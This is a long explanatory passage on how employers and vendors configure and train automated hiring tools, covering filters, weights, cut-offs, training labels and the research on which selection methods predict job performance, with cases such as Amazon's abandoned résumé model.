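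Fuller and colleagues report that most companies add new skills to an old job description instead of writing a new one, so requirements from earlier versions of the job pile up. Preferred items can also become requirements in practice. By the end of the 2010s, a corporate job posting drew about 250 applications on average, and companies typically interviewed four to six people, or roughly 2 percent of applicants. With so few interviews, a few points for a "nice to have" certificate can decide who gets one.

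Employers' behaviour suggests that some requirements are less necessary than they look. After the recession of 2008, many employers asked for higher qualifications than people already in those jobs had. In March 2021, when workers were scarce, the labour-market data company Burning Glass estimated that the number of job postings requiring no experience had risen by two-thirds since 2019. Some of the dropped requirements may have served mainly to limit applications. It may also be that the work needed experience and employers settled for less, or planned to provide more training.

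Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing "negative" filters, which exclude people for lacking a degree or having a gap, with "affirmative" ones that select for a few skills connected with good performance. This would probably have helped the call-centre applicant who took a year off to care for a parent. But an affirmative filter still rejects people without the chosen skills, so its usefulness depends on which skills the employer chooses. An employer that replaces "no gaps" with "enthusiasm" still hasn't tested whether enthusiasm predicts good performance.

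### Weights

A tool that scores several characteristics may let the operator decide how much weight each one gets. The tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. In the processes the ICO examined, recruiters set weights for features such as adaptability or resourcefulness, which the tool used to calculate a suitability score.

Unlike filters, weights let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which may not be what the manager intended. An agent who charms callers but cannot use the booking system might outscore someone competent at both, even though the job requires a minimum level of both skills.

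The weights on the screen may also differ from the influence each score really has. Suppose the manager gives patience and typing 50 percent each. Patience scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, typing scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between patience and the total is then

0.5 × 5 / √[(0.5 × 5)² + (0.5 × 20)²] = 2.5 / 10.31 = 0.24

The same calculation for typing gives 0.97. The manager asked for equal importance, but the result is very nearly a ranking by typing speed. A vendor can prevent this by putting the scores on a common scale before applying the weights, but a manager who sees only two sliders at 50 percent can't tell whether the vendor has done this.

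Some employers specify less than this. Recruiters in Sheard's study who had worked with vendors on customised models named targets such as "fit to role", "success in the role" and "ideal person". If the employer does not define what "fit" consists of, the definition will come from the vendor or the data.

Settings that look administrative can change what a score measures. One of Sheard's recruiters allowed 30 seconds for each warm-up question in a video interview and two minutes for questions about past behaviour. A careers coach complained that candidates often did not know the limit in advance and that the system cut them off halfway through an answer. Their scores would then depend partly on how quickly they got to the point, however much weight the manager had given to what they said. A call centre might value that speed, but it should decide deliberately to measure it.

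A weight also cannot help an applicant who never finishes the assessment. Two recruiters who hired health workers mainly from south-east Asia and India reported very high drop-out rates among candidates from non-English-speaking backgrounds. One put the rate at 50 percent for a written assessment system. The other put it at 90 percent for video interviews and stopped using the video tool.

### Cut-offs and shortlist length

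An operator can set a pass mark or ask for a fixed number of names. With a pass mark of 70, the number of people who get through depends on who applies. A shortlist of ten always contains ten people, whether three applicants are suitable or fifty. A pass mark is better for a manager who wants to meet anyone who could do the job, if the score is good enough to support one. A manager who has time for only ten interviews needs the shortlist, but will probably miss suitable people whenever many apply.

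The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an employer's system may reject an application below a set threshold before any recruiter can review it. *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, which found that 37 percent of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment staff automated rejections entirely.

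A tool can end up with a pass mark that nobody meant to set. The same chapter describes an employer whose tool labelled applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers, and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants, although most employers believed that their tools were only supporting human decisions. An employer that introduces colours to help managers decide whom to read first might therefore create a cut-off at the boundary of the red band without intending to.

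Vendors may not have built the score for that purpose. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on the ICO's audits of consenting companies that develop or provide these products, carried out between August 2023 and May 2024. The providers meant all the audited tools to support recruiters' decisions, and most tools gave only indicative grades or scores, or suggested an applicant's traits or skills. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted most of them in full. The audits, which excluded generative AI, examined data protection, so they do not show whether the tools picked good employees.

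One provider launched its tool without formally testing its accuracy, relying on it being "at least better than random". The tool graded very limited areas, managers' training explained that the grades were only indicative, and recruiters could correct them. The ICO said that this level of accuracy would usually not be enough for a tool that made decisions without human intervention. A manager who sets a pass mark, or stops reading applications below a certain grade, is therefore using the grades in a new way without new evidence that they are accurate enough for it.

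Even a useful score separates close applicants poorly. In *Help Wanted*, a report on hiring algorithms for the research organisation Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) warn that scores and rankings can exaggerate unimportant differences between similar candidates. In the earlier example, the tool's scores correlate 0.40 with the goal. If the scores and the goal both follow bell curves, an applicant who scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another has about a 51 percent chance of being the better agent. With a gap of a full standard deviation, the chance is 62 percent. Employers need a cutoff somewhere, and picking the higher scorers is still better than picking at random, but the manager should not read much into the difference between the last applicant on the list and the first one left off.

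An employer can check whether a cut-off is too strict by examining the applicants who score below it. The ICO's chapter on fairness describes an employer that did not track how often its reviewers offered jobs to applicants with a red score. Those figures would be easy to collect. A high number of offers would suggest that the tool was underrating people, but a low number would mean very little if the reviewers had barely looked at those applicants.

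### The stage the tool serves

An employer also chooses where in the hiring process to put the tool. The employers in *Key findings* tended to use automation early, before applicants had met anyone, and mainly for jobs that attract many applicants or for people at the start of their careers. In one example, a company received around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gave an automated personality assessment to everyone who met the basic requirements.

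The same mistake has different consequences at different stages of hiring. If a tool passes a weak applicant at the start, the employer wastes an interview, but if it passes one at the end, the employer makes a bad hire. Rejecting a good applicant is usually irreversible at either stage. Zhao and Wei argue against a single match score partly because of these differences. A cut-off that makes sense for a final decision may be much too strict for a first sift.

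*Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) studies algorithms that select applicants while trying to reduce bias. Developers typically instruct these algorithms to choose the best people to hire, when the employer wants a list of people to interview. An algorithm that treats its selections as final will choose safe applicants over those who might turn out either very good or very bad, even though an interview could show which of the risky applicants are excellent.

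In an invented example, an employer has one job to fill and two interview slots, and rates each applicant's future value from 0 to 100.

| Applicant | Value if hired | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 for certain | 60 |
| B | 58 for certain | 58 |
| C | 90 or 20, equally likely | 55 |

A tool that ranks people by average value sends A and B to interview, and the employer hires A, worth 60. If the tool sends A and C instead, the employer learns from the interview whether C is worth 90. Half the time C is, and the employer hires C. Otherwise it hires A, so the average value of the hire is 75. C is therefore the better choice for the second interview, despite having the lowest average. If the interview revealed nothing about C, the employer would hire A anyway and gain nothing from the change.

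Xu and Zhang modified an existing algorithm to account for the later interviews and tested it on data about almost 8,000 employees of a Fortune 500 company. The new version cut the cost of human interviewing by 11 percent while meeting its goals for finding strong applicants and avoiding bias. They also found that setting an algorithm to hire when it is used to screen can introduce new biases. The 11 percent figure comes from one company's records and one family of algorithms, so it may differ for other employers. But the reasoning applies to any tool that ranks uncertain applicants as though nobody would check them afterwards.

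Here the tool lacks the information that interviews come next, which is a different error from asking for the wrong trait. Even if the call-centre manager replaced "enthusiasm" with a perfect description of a good agent, the shortlist could still be poor. The manager might never think to mention the interviews, because everybody in the office knows about them. Some tools may also have no field for this information, in which case only the vendor can correct the problem.

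### A filter on distance from work

A distance filter can seem sensible and still have effects its operator did not foresee. The manager enters a maximum distance, and the tool removes everyone who lives farther away. In Proskauer's *AI at Work* (2025), two of the firm's employment lawyers imagine an employer doing this because distant applicants may be less serious about the job. They point out that many places are highly segregated by race and ethnicity, so the filter could mostly remove applicants of particular races. This could create an adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. The lawyers add that the manager may not notice, because the software shows only the applicants who are left.

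Distance from work may predict something the employer cares about. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted staff to stay longer and found that distance was the most important variable for predicting how long they stayed. Distance was also strongly correlated with race. A validation study against length of stay would have supported a distance filter without showing whom it excluded. If the employer also wanted fair access to its jobs, an objective based only on length of stay omitted that goal.

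The filter can also be a crude way to screen out tiring commutes. A ten-mile limit keeps an applicant who lives eight miles away with no bus and rejects one who lives twelve miles away on a direct train line. Asking applicants whether they can reach the site for an early shift would come closer to what the manager wants to know.

### When the setting does what the operator wants

Harmful settings can be deliberate. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Sheard recounts allegations that the company programmed its system to automatically reject women over 55 and men over 60, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company agreed to pay $365,000 in a settlement that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission announced in 2023.

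If the allegations are right, the company excluded people deliberately, because the objective its operator set matched what the company wanted and the tool applied it accurately. Training in measurement would not have prevented this. Evidence about who performs well gives the call-centre manager with the experience filter a reason to change the setting, because that manager wants good agents and is failing to get them. It gives no such reason to an employer that wants to avoid older workers. The two cases therefore need different remedies, even though the law may hold both responsible.

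In its 2024 audits, the ICO found that some vendors' search tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One vendor inferred gender and ethnicity from names and other profile information, and let recruiters filter groups in or out of the results. The ICO considered such inferences too inaccurate even for monitoring bias, so a recruiter using this filter could exclude people for characteristics they did not have.

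Sheard believed that all her participants were using their systems in good faith. Outsiders may find this harder to judge, because the same filter on graduation year could come from a manager who wants up-to-date training or from one who does not want older staff. How the employer responds when it learns whom the filter has been rejecting is better evidence of its intent.

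## What people who hire believe predicts performance, and what does

Most employers who choose a poor setting for a hiring tool probably believe it will find them good staff. If many employers share a mistaken belief, the same applicants lose out repeatedly, whereas if employers' mistakes were random, an applicant wrongly rejected by one would have a fair chance with the next. A vendor that sees the same setting from hundreds of customers also has little reason to question it.

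### Surveys of HR staff

Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002), in *HR professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*, asked 5,000 human resources (HR) professionals whether they agreed with research findings in their field, and 959 replied. The respondents had far less faith in intelligence and personality tests than the research supported.

Nearly two decades later, in *Selection Myths*, Fisher, Risavy and colleagues asked 453 HR practitioners in the United States and Canada to mark eight of the same statements about selection, and two new ones, as "true", "false" or "uncertain". All ten were false according to the research the study relied on. The table shows the share who answered "true" to eight of the ten. "Intelligence" here means general mental ability, also called cognitive ability.

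| Statement | "True" in 2002 | "True" in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness predicts performance better than intelligence | 72% | 55% |
| Companies that screen for values get better performance than those that screen for intelligence | 57% | 61% |
| High intelligence is a disadvantage in a low-skilled job | 46% | 31% |
| Integrity tests work badly because so many people lie on them | 34% | 46% |
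| Personality inventories differ very little in how well they predict performance | 28% | 34% |
| The most valid interviews are designed around each applicant's unique background | 19% | 58% |
| Emotional intelligence predicts performance better than general intelligence | not asked | 53% |
| A handwriting expert can help predict performance | not asked | 22% |

Respondents' errors were mostly in the same direction. They favoured values, character and a personal approach to each applicant, and they doubted tests. Fisher and colleagues cite similar results from the Netherlands and Australia, so the pattern is not limited to one group of Americans.

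The jump on interviews, from 19 to 58 percent, is harder to interpret and may not mean that HR staff became worse informed. The 2002 respondents belonged to a professional association, while the later ones came from a commercial survey panel. About a quarter of the panel had no education beyond high school, and about a third did not have a conventional HR job title. The later survey also contained only false statements, so people who expected a mixture may have marked some of them "true".

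In the later survey, years in HR had almost no correlation with the number of correct answers, and people with HR certificates did no better than people without them. Respondents who said they regularly conducted validity studies did worse on seven of the ten statements. Fisher and colleagues suspect that some of them meant something else by "validity study". An employer's claim that it validates its hiring methods is therefore weak evidence until somebody has looked at the study.

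The same respondents estimated, on average, that an employer can predict 60 percent of the variance in job performance at the time of hiring. That would require a validity coefficient of about 0.77. The best combination of two measures in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review reached 0.65, which accounts for 42 percent of the variance. Later work has lowered many of the review's estimates.

### Confidence in intuition

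Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, argues that ignorance of the research only partly explains why employers rely on intuition. One of his students surveyed 206 HR professionals, who agreed by more than three to one that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By a similar margin, they also agreed that an informal conversation reveals more, and that they could "read between the lines" to tell whether someone was suitable.

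Highhouse attributes this to two beliefs that people seldom state. They think near-perfect prediction is possible, so a test that leaves most of the variance unexplained looks like a failure. They also think judging people is a skill that improves with practice. Research on clinicians, parole boards and admissions committees gives little support to the second belief. In a 1943 study of University of Minnesota students, a combination of school rank and an aptitude test correlated 0.45 with later academic achievement. When counsellors added their own judgement to the same information, the correlation fell to 0.35.

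Defenders of expert judgement reply that a formula misses rare but decisive facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but ignores their broken leg. Highhouse accepts that such facts exist, but says experts think they have found them too often and gain very little accuracy from them overall.

*Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, suggests that these beliefs survive because managers often get no feedback about the candidates they reject and probably assume that those rejections were right. Each rejection then looks to them like another success. Screening software can add thousands of these apparent successes.

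### The revised validity estimates

For more than two decades, the standard summary of which hiring methods work was Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, which averaged validity coefficients over many studies. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens revised its figures in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the changes for practitioners. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from HumRRO, a research organisation whose board Sackett chaired, also reports the main results.

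| Predictor | Average validity, 1998 | Average validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by set rules. In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job, like the mock call in the call-centre example.

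Some estimates changed because of new data, but much of the fall came from a statistical correction. As with the combat pilots, test scores vary less among the people selected than among all applicants, which lowers correlations. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upwards to correct for it.

To measure the restriction, researchers need scores from both applicants and hires. They usually have both only in predictive studies, which test applicants and check their performance later. Earlier reviewers took the average adjustment from those studies and applied it to every study, including the concurrent ones, about 80 percent of the total, which test people already in the job. Employers had usually chosen those workers by some other method, so their scores on the new test varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have. A large adjustment therefore overstated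 how well the test predicted performance.

Researchers Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only when the earlier selection method correlates above about 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions. Their view is supported by the fact that different types of predictor almost always correlate below 0.50, though nobody knows exactly how the employers in most of the old studies chose their staff. Sackett and colleagues made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for one, so some of their figures may be a little low.

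The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen again. A review of 113 studies from this century found an average of 0.23, which would move it from fifth to twelfth among the predictors Sackett and colleagues compared. The review suggests that this is because the older studies came mainly from manufacturing, while more of today's work depends on cooperation with colleagues. Cognitive ability still predicts success in training very well, and it may matter more in complex jobs than the average suggests.

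Fisher and colleagues marked respondents wrong for ranking conscientiousness or emotional intelligence above general intelligence, partly based on the 1998 figures. With the validity of cognitive ability revised to 0.31 or 0.23, those respondents were less wrong than their marks suggest, and some may have been right. The revisions also strengthen the case against unstructured interviews, because the average structured interview now has more than twice the validity of the average unstructured one. The best-supported conclusion about employers' errors is therefore that they trust personal impressions too much.

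### How much the averages vary

Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, with the middle 80 percent of settings ranging from 0.18 to 0.66. An employer near the bottom of that range would do about as well with an average unstructured interview.

Some of this variation comes from how carefully people design the interview, and some from what each study counts as good performance. Hough and Oswald add that structure alone does not explain why these interviews predict well. A call centre's interview can be structured, with every applicant asked the same ten questions, even if those questions are irrelevant to the job. Ideally, the interview measures the same characteristics as the performance record, which is much more likely if the employer has done a job analysis.

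For a cautious employer, the low end of the range may matter more than the average. Sackett and colleagues compare structured interviews with a questionnaire about applicants' past experiences, scored by which answers have predicted performance. The questionnaire has a lower average, 0.38, but its range starts higher, at 0.26. However, developing it requires a large sample, which rules it out for most small employers.

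Most of the strongest predictors are specific to the job. Psychologists distinguish a sample of the work from a sign, which is a characteristic someone thinks the work requires. The call-centre manager's three settings are all signs. A mock call would be a sample, and a question about how an applicant once dealt with an angry customer would be a less direct one.

An employer can't tell from these averages how well a particular AI tool works. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough validity studies of newer methods, such as games and automated scoring of video interviews, to make a comparison.

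### Recovering an operator's implicit objective

Surveys reveal what people believe about hiring in general. To find out what one manager rewards in practice, psychologists use policy capturing, which works backwards from the manager's judgements. In the call centre it could go like this:

1. Someone writes 80 invented applicant profiles that vary in experience, employment gaps, mock-call score and the enthusiasm of the cover letter. Each attribute varies independently of the others, so that their effects can be separated.
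2. The manager rates every profile from 1 to 10. A few appear twice, to check whether the manager is consistent.
3. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings from the attributes.
4. The manager divides 100 points among the attributes according to how much each one matters, and someone compares the points with the regression weights.

With the ratings and attributes standardised, the regression is

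rating = b₁ × experience + b₂ × gap + b₃ × mock call + b₄ × enthusiasm + error

Because the attributes are independent, each attribute explains a share of the variation in ratings equal to the square of its weight. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Attribute | Weight, b | b² | Share of explained variation | Points the manager gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.60 | 0.36 | 55% | 20 |
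| Employment gap | −0.40 | 0.16 | 25% | 10 |
| Mock call | 0.30 | 0.09 | 14% | 50 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6% | 20 |

The manager says the mock call matters most, but rates applicants mainly on experience. The four attributes together explain 65 percent of the variation in the ratings. The rest comes from inconsistency and from any rule that a weighted sum cannot express, such as forgiving a gap only when the mock call is excellent.

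Highhouse, with Filip Lievens and Wilfried De Corte, used this method to study retail managers and found that they gave more weight to whatever characteristic an unstructured interview had assessed. Extraversion counted for more when the interview covered it and a written test covered intelligence, but intelligence counted for more when the researchers swapped the two formats. On a hiring tool's settings page, these managers would normally be weighting only the characteristics, so their answers would probably miss the effect of how each one was assessed.

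The difference between the stated and recovered weights does not show which set is closer to the goal. The manager may have learned from years of hiring that experience matters without ever putting it into words, or may dislike résumé gaps for no good reason. Only evidence about later performance can settle that. But the difference is a reason for the manager to pause before entering either set into a tool. Running the same 80 profiles through the tool could also show whether its scores follow the stated weights, the recovered ones or neither.

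### Why rough weights may be good enough

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives perhaps the best reason not to worry too much about operators' weights. It compares expert judges with several simple formulas that used the same information, based on how well each one's predictions correlated with the actual outcome. One formula used the judge's own weights, recovered by policy capturing. Another used random weights, with only the direction of each variable's effect fixed in advance, and a third weighted every variable equally.

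| What people predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

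A model fitted to a judge's past decisions predicted better than the judge every time, because it applied the judge's policy consistently. Models with random weights did about as well as that model or better, and models with equal weights beat both. Regression weights fitted to past cases often did worse than equal weights on new cases, because they also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights are worth using, but few employers have that many records for one job.

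The evidence is thinner than the four rows suggest, because the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students and the judges' figure for faculty ratings is based on only 23. Still, there is a mathematical reason to expect the result. If two standardised variables *X* and *Y* are unrelated, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate 0.80. If *X* and *Y* correlate 0.50, the two scores correlate 0.93, so two managers who gave the attributes these opposite weights would rank applicants in much the same order.

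By this argument, an operator who types rough weights into a screening tool may well choose better than if they read the applications themselves. But Dawes requires that someone choose the right variables, give each the right sign and put them on a common scale. In an invented example, three unrelated attributes each correlate 0.30 with the operator's goal.

| What the operator does | Correlation of the total score with the goal |
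|---|---|
| Weights all three equally, which is optimal here | 0.52 |
| Gives one attribute three times the weight of the others | 0.45 |
| Adds a fourth attribute that predicts nothing | 0.45 |
| Leaves one attribute out | 0.42 |
| Gives one attribute the wrong sign | 0.17 |
| Replaces two attributes with ones that predict nothing | 0.17 |

The gain from selection is proportional to this correlation, so either of the last two errors reduces the employer's benefit by two-thirds, and an unequal weight reduces it by about an eighth.

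The same distinction applies to the survey answers. Someone who thinks conscientiousness predicts performance better than intelligence has at worst weighted the two wrongly, which would rarely do much damage if they used both. Paying for handwriting analysis adds a variable that predicts nothing. Believing that intelligence is a disadvantage in low-skilled work is more dangerous, because a manager might then mark good applicants down or filter them out as overqualified.

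Dawes thought people could meet the conditions, because he believed experts know what to look for, even though they are bad at combining it. But in his studies, researchers chose the variables, such as grades and test scores, and gave them to the judges. An operator facing an empty settings page also has to choose the variables, and the surveys give little reason to expect operators to choose well.

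His result also depends on how the attributes relate to one another and to the goal. It assumes that more of an attribute is always better, which is false of experience if very experienced agents get bored and leave. It is weaker when attributes conflict. If *X* and *Y* correlate −0.50, as service and length of stay might among people willing to work for a low wage, the two scores with reversed weights correlate only 0.50, and the manager has to decide which attribute matters more. The result also doesn't protect applicants from a hard filter such as "no gaps". Replacing that filter with a modest weight would limit the damage even if the manager were wrong about gaps.

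An employer and a psychologist could divide a hiring decision, with the employer saying what good work is and the psychologist finding measures of it. Denver divided a decision this way after its police wanted new ammunition in 1974 and critics and supporters argued over particular bullets. Two researchers asked policymakers what the bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the points, so the researchers weighted them equally, and everyone accepted the resulting choice.

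### Managers who overrule a test

If operators' intuitions are unreliable, letting them overrule a tool might make hiring worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied this at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company supplied an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the grade but could hire whom they liked.

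Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and their first weeks were paid training, so the companies cared a great deal about how long workers stayed. Sites began using the test at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. In the 2017 manuscript, people hired after their site began using the test stayed about 25 percent longer, after adjustments for site, date and local conditions.

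The researchers then counted exceptions, meaning cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. Managers made about 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. If managers had used good private information, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

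A second comparison used applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens also stayed longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but only by 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

Managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, at six companies, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got higher output. The study did not measure the quality of the work, so it would have missed any benefit from managers picking kinder or more careful people.

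The researchers did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. The data also lack job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined would look like an exception made by the manager. The result held among only the applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, which makes that explanation less likely without ruling it out. The finding compares managers who made more exceptions with those who made fewer, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent decisions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be more valuable in skilled or team-based jobs, and that the managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired.

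The supplier had also built this test from records of which answers predicted later performance in that kind of job. A score based only on a manager's own untested settings lacks that evidence, so the study is no reason to stop a recruiter from interviewing someone the call centre's three-year filter rejected.

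## Tools that learn the goal from past hiring records

Some employers let the software set the weights. They supply records of past applicants or staff with an outcome for each person, such as whether the company hired them or how long they stayed. The vendor fits a model that predicts this outcome from each person's application, and the tool scores new applicants by their predicted outcome. Computer scientists call this method supervised learning and the recorded outcome the label or target variable.

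The operator sets the objective by choosing the label, even without writing a filter. If the call-centre manager labels five years of records "hired" or "not hired", the tool will favour applicants like those the company used to hire. If the label is "still here after a year", it will favour applicants who seem likely to stay. The two labels could produce very different rankings of the same applications.

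### What each label rewards

Every label is a criterion, so it can be deficient or contaminated like any other.

| Label | What it leaves out | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter advanced the application | Whether the person could do the job | The recruiter's preferences, haste and mood |
| The applicant got an interview | How the interview went, and the work itself | How many interview slots were free that month |
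| The company hired the applicant | How the person then performed | Interviewers' impressions, and whether the applicant had a better offer |
| The manager's rating | Anything the manager does not see | The manager's likes and dislikes |
| Length of stay | The quality of the work | Pay, shifts, commuting and the local job market |

A tool trained on either of the first two labels predicts what a recruiter would do, so it inherits the recruiter's mistaken beliefs, though it may still save time. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) say developers typically train screening tools on recruiters' past decisions because those are the data they have. Their example is LinkedIn's recommendation tool for recruiters, which has no information about how people later perform.

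The label "hired" combines the employer's decision to make an offer with the applicant's decision to accept it. A tool trained on this label may mark down strong applicants who usually get better offers elsewhere. That could suit an employer that needs to fill vacancies quickly, but the employer should know that it has asked the tool for people who are likely to accept.

Ratings and length of stay are closer to what most employers want, but employers have them for far fewer people. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied recruitment for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. In the two years of training data, 48,719 people applied and 2,617 got interviews, but only 296 had performance ratings. The employer can therefore train a model on tens of thousands of recruiters' decisions or on a few hundred performance ratings from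 managers. The larger set will usually give a more precise model, but that model will predict recruiters' decisions rather than job performance.

### How data scientists and clients settle on a label

Few clients start with a specific label for the model to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One project was for a business that sold car dealers leads, the details of people looking for loans. The business wanted better leads, but the team had no direct measure of a lead's quality and eventually used credit scores instead. Passi and Barocas found that teams and their clients keep renegotiating the problem, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

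In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn vague ideas, such as a patient's need for care, into labels a model can predict. The data scientists wanted a label to be valid, but also simple, predictable, obtainable with few resources and usable elsewhere. When a label failed on one of these points, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one.

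Neither study looked at hiring, but both describe pressures that a hiring vendor would also face. Predictability is the most worrying of these criteria. If a team replaces "serves callers well" with "passed the phone screen" because the model predicts the second more accurately, it will report better accuracy while moving away from the goal, and the client may see only the improved figure.

### When cost stood in for need

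The best-measured case of a poorly chosen label comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care.

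The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the patients the software automatically selected for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised this to 46.5 percent.

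They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of label can change who gets selected.

The researchers could measure the error because they had test results and diagnoses as well as bills. An employer that trains a tool on managers' ratings rarely has a better record of performance to check those ratings against. The hospitals also had health records for patients the software had not selected, but an employer knows nothing about the later work of people it never hired.

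### Missing outcomes are not failures

Zhao and Wei show how much of a recorded hiring outcome comes from the employer's own behaviour. For a given applicant and job, they split the probability of a recorded success into three parts:

P(Y = 1) = P(E = 1) × P(A = 1 | E = 1) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1, E = 1)

*E* is exposure, such as a recruiter opening the application. *A* is the action that must come before the outcome, such as hiring the person. *Y* is the outcome, such as the person becoming a good agent. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that someone becomes a good agent given that a recruiter opened their application and the company hired them.

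Suppose 1,000 people applied to the call centre in the past, and recruiters disliked employment gaps.

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | 200 |
| Recruiter opened the application | 400 | 40 |
| Hired | 200 | 10 |
| Good agent after a year | 100 | 6 |
| Good agents as a share of applicants | 12.5% | 3% |
| Good agents as a share of people hired | 50% | 60% |

Applicants with a gap had a 0.20 chance of having their application opened, a 0.25 chance of being hired if it was opened, and a 0.60 chance of succeeding if hired, which multiply to 0.03. For everyone else, each chance was 0.50, which gives 0.125. If a developer labels the 106 successes 1 for "good agent" and everybody else 0, the tool will learn that applicants without gaps are about four times as likely to succeed. Yet among the people hired, those with a gap did slightly better. The difference the tool learned comes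 from which applications recruiters opened and whom they hired.

The zeros are wrong for 790 of the 1,000 people, because the company never hired them and nobody knows how they would have done in the job. Zhao and Wei call such outcomes "structurally missing or censored", and a developer should leave them blank.

Training only on the people hired avoids this error, but it doesn't recover the missing outcomes. The ten hired applicants with gaps are too few to support a conclusion, and recruiters may have made exceptions only for the strongest. The true success rate for applicants with gaps could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all 190 of the others would have failed, to 98 percent, if all would have succeeded. For applicants without gaps, the range is 12.5 to 87.5 percent, so the records alone cannot establish which group has the higher success rate. The employer needs either an assumption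 about the people it rejected or new evidence, for instance from hiring some lower-scored applicants to see how they perform.

According to Li and colleagues, developers commonly train hiring tools on recruiters' interview decisions, or on hiring outcomes that are set to zero for everyone who was not interviewed. Both methods treat a recruiter's decision as if it were a good one, and Li and colleagues cite research finding that both tend to produce more bias against racial minorities.

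Researchers can fill some of the gaps by following applicants to other employers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. But success elsewhere is not the same as good work at the hiring company, and it depends on other employers' choices, which may reflect the same biases.

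### Amazon's abandoned résumé model

In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing anonymous people familiar with it. The developers trained the models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges.

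Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

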